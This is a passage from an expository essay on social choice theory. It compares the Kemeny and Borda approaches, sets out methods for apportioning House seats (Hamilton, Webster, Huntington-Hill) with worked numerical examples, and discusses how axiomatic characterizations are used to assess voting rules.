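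The second purpose still leaves a choice between finding the ranking most likely to be correct and finding the candidate most likely to be the best. Suppose one of the six possible rankings is correct, all six are equally likely at the start, and a voter's ranking becomes less likely with each pair it gets wrong. The Kemeny ranking, ABC, is then the most likely to be correct, with 4 disagreements. But B may still be the candidate most likely to be the best, because B comes first in both BAC and BCA, which have 5 and 6 disagreements, while the only other ranking with A first is ACB, which has 9.

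In Condorcet's model, B is more likely to be the best candidate if voters judge each pair correctly less than about 59% of the time, and A is more likely if they are right more often. Someone who wants a correct answer must therefore also decide whether to look for the best ranking or the best candidate, and may need to know how reliable the voters are.

### Sharing out seats

Theorists can leave the choice between Borda and Kemeny open, but the United States has to divide 435 House seats among the states after every census. A state's quota is its share of the population times the number of seats, and it is rarely a whole number. The quota rule requires each state to get its quota rounded up or down.

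Alexander Hamilton's method satisfies this rule. It rounds every quota down and gives the leftover seats to the states with the largest remainders. But suppose three states share 100 seats, with populations in thousands:

| State | First population | Quota | Seats | Later population | Quota | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 3,045 | 30.45 | 31 | 3,050 | 30.29 | 30 |
| East | 140 | 1.40 | 1 | 140 | 1.39 | 2 |
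| South | 6,815 | 68.15 | 68 | 6,880 | 68.32 | 68 |

North loses a seat to East even though North has grown and East hasn't, which is called a population paradox. Michel Balinski and Young proved that, with at least four states and enough seats, no method can both satisfy the quota rule and always avoid such paradoxes.

They first show that, under some basic conditions, only divisor methods avoid population paradoxes. These methods divide every population by the same number and round the results, adjusting that number until the results add up to the number of seats. They then show that every divisor method breaks the quota rule for some populations. For example, suppose one state has 9.2 million people, five others have 160,000 each, and there are 100 seats. The quotas are 92 and 1.6. Rounding them in the usual way would give 102 seats, so we have to raise the divisor from 100,000 to about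 102,000. The small states still round up to 2, but the large state falls to 90, two seats below its exact quota.

In 1975 Balinski and Young published a uniqueness theorem for a method that satisfies the quota rule and never takes a seat from a state just because the House has grown. They later gave up the method because it allows population paradoxes, and recommended Daniel Webster's divisor method, which rounds at the halfway point. They argued that Webster's method favours neither large nor small states, and that it is the only method free of population paradoxes under which moving a seat from one state to another can never bring both closer to their quotas. It can break the quota rule, but they found that this would very rarely happen with realistic populations.

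Congress had adopted another divisor method in 1941, named after Edward Huntington and Joseph Hill. It rounds at the geometric mean of the two nearest whole numbers, √(n(n + 1)), so a state needs a quotient of only 1.41 to get a second seat, compared with 1.5 under Webster's method. Webster's method would have changed only one seat that year, giving Michigan 18 instead of 17 and Arkansas 6 instead of 7.

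Each method minimizes a different kind of inequality. With 17 seats for Michigan and 7 for Arkansas, Michigan's average district had 11.0% more people than Arkansas's. With 18 and 6, Arkansas's would have had 11.3% more than Michigan's, so the Huntington-Hill method gave the smaller relative difference. But the gap in representatives per million people was 0.357 with 17 and 7 seats and would have been 0.347 with 18 and 6, so Webster's method gave the smaller absolute difference. Mathematics can't determine whether to compare ratios or differences. Politics also mattered, because Arkansas reliably elected Democrats and the vote in Congress largely followed party lines.

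The House still uses the Huntington-Hill method. After the 2020 census, Webster's method would have given New York and Ohio one more seat each, and Montana and Rhode Island one fewer. Montana challenged the Huntington-Hill method in court, and in 1992 the Supreme Court held unanimously that Congress had the authority to choose it.

### What theorists use axioms for

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that a characterization theorem may single out a class of solutions instead of just one. Such a theorem can still be useful. Young proved in 1975 that only scoring rules, which award a fixed number of points for each place in a voter's ranking, satisfy anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement and continuity. Anyone who accepts those axioms can reject the Kemeny rule and need only choose how many points each place earns.

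Axioms can also expose faults in a method that people already use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, plurality rule is the most widely used method, but it can elect a candidate who would lose to every rival in a pairwise vote. In one of the entry's examples, 8 of 21 voters rank A first and the other 13 rank A last, yet A wins because B has only 7 first places and C has 6. This fault is a good reason to replace plurality rule, whether one prefers Borda's method or Condorcet's.

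The same entry reports that the dispute between supporters of those two methods "is not settled", more than two centuries after it began, but the theorems have made it more exact. In the five-voter example, anyone who wants B to win has to explain why the group should reject a candidate whom a majority prefers to each of the others, while anyone who wants A to win has to explain why adding six voters who are perfectly tied among themselves should be able to change the result.
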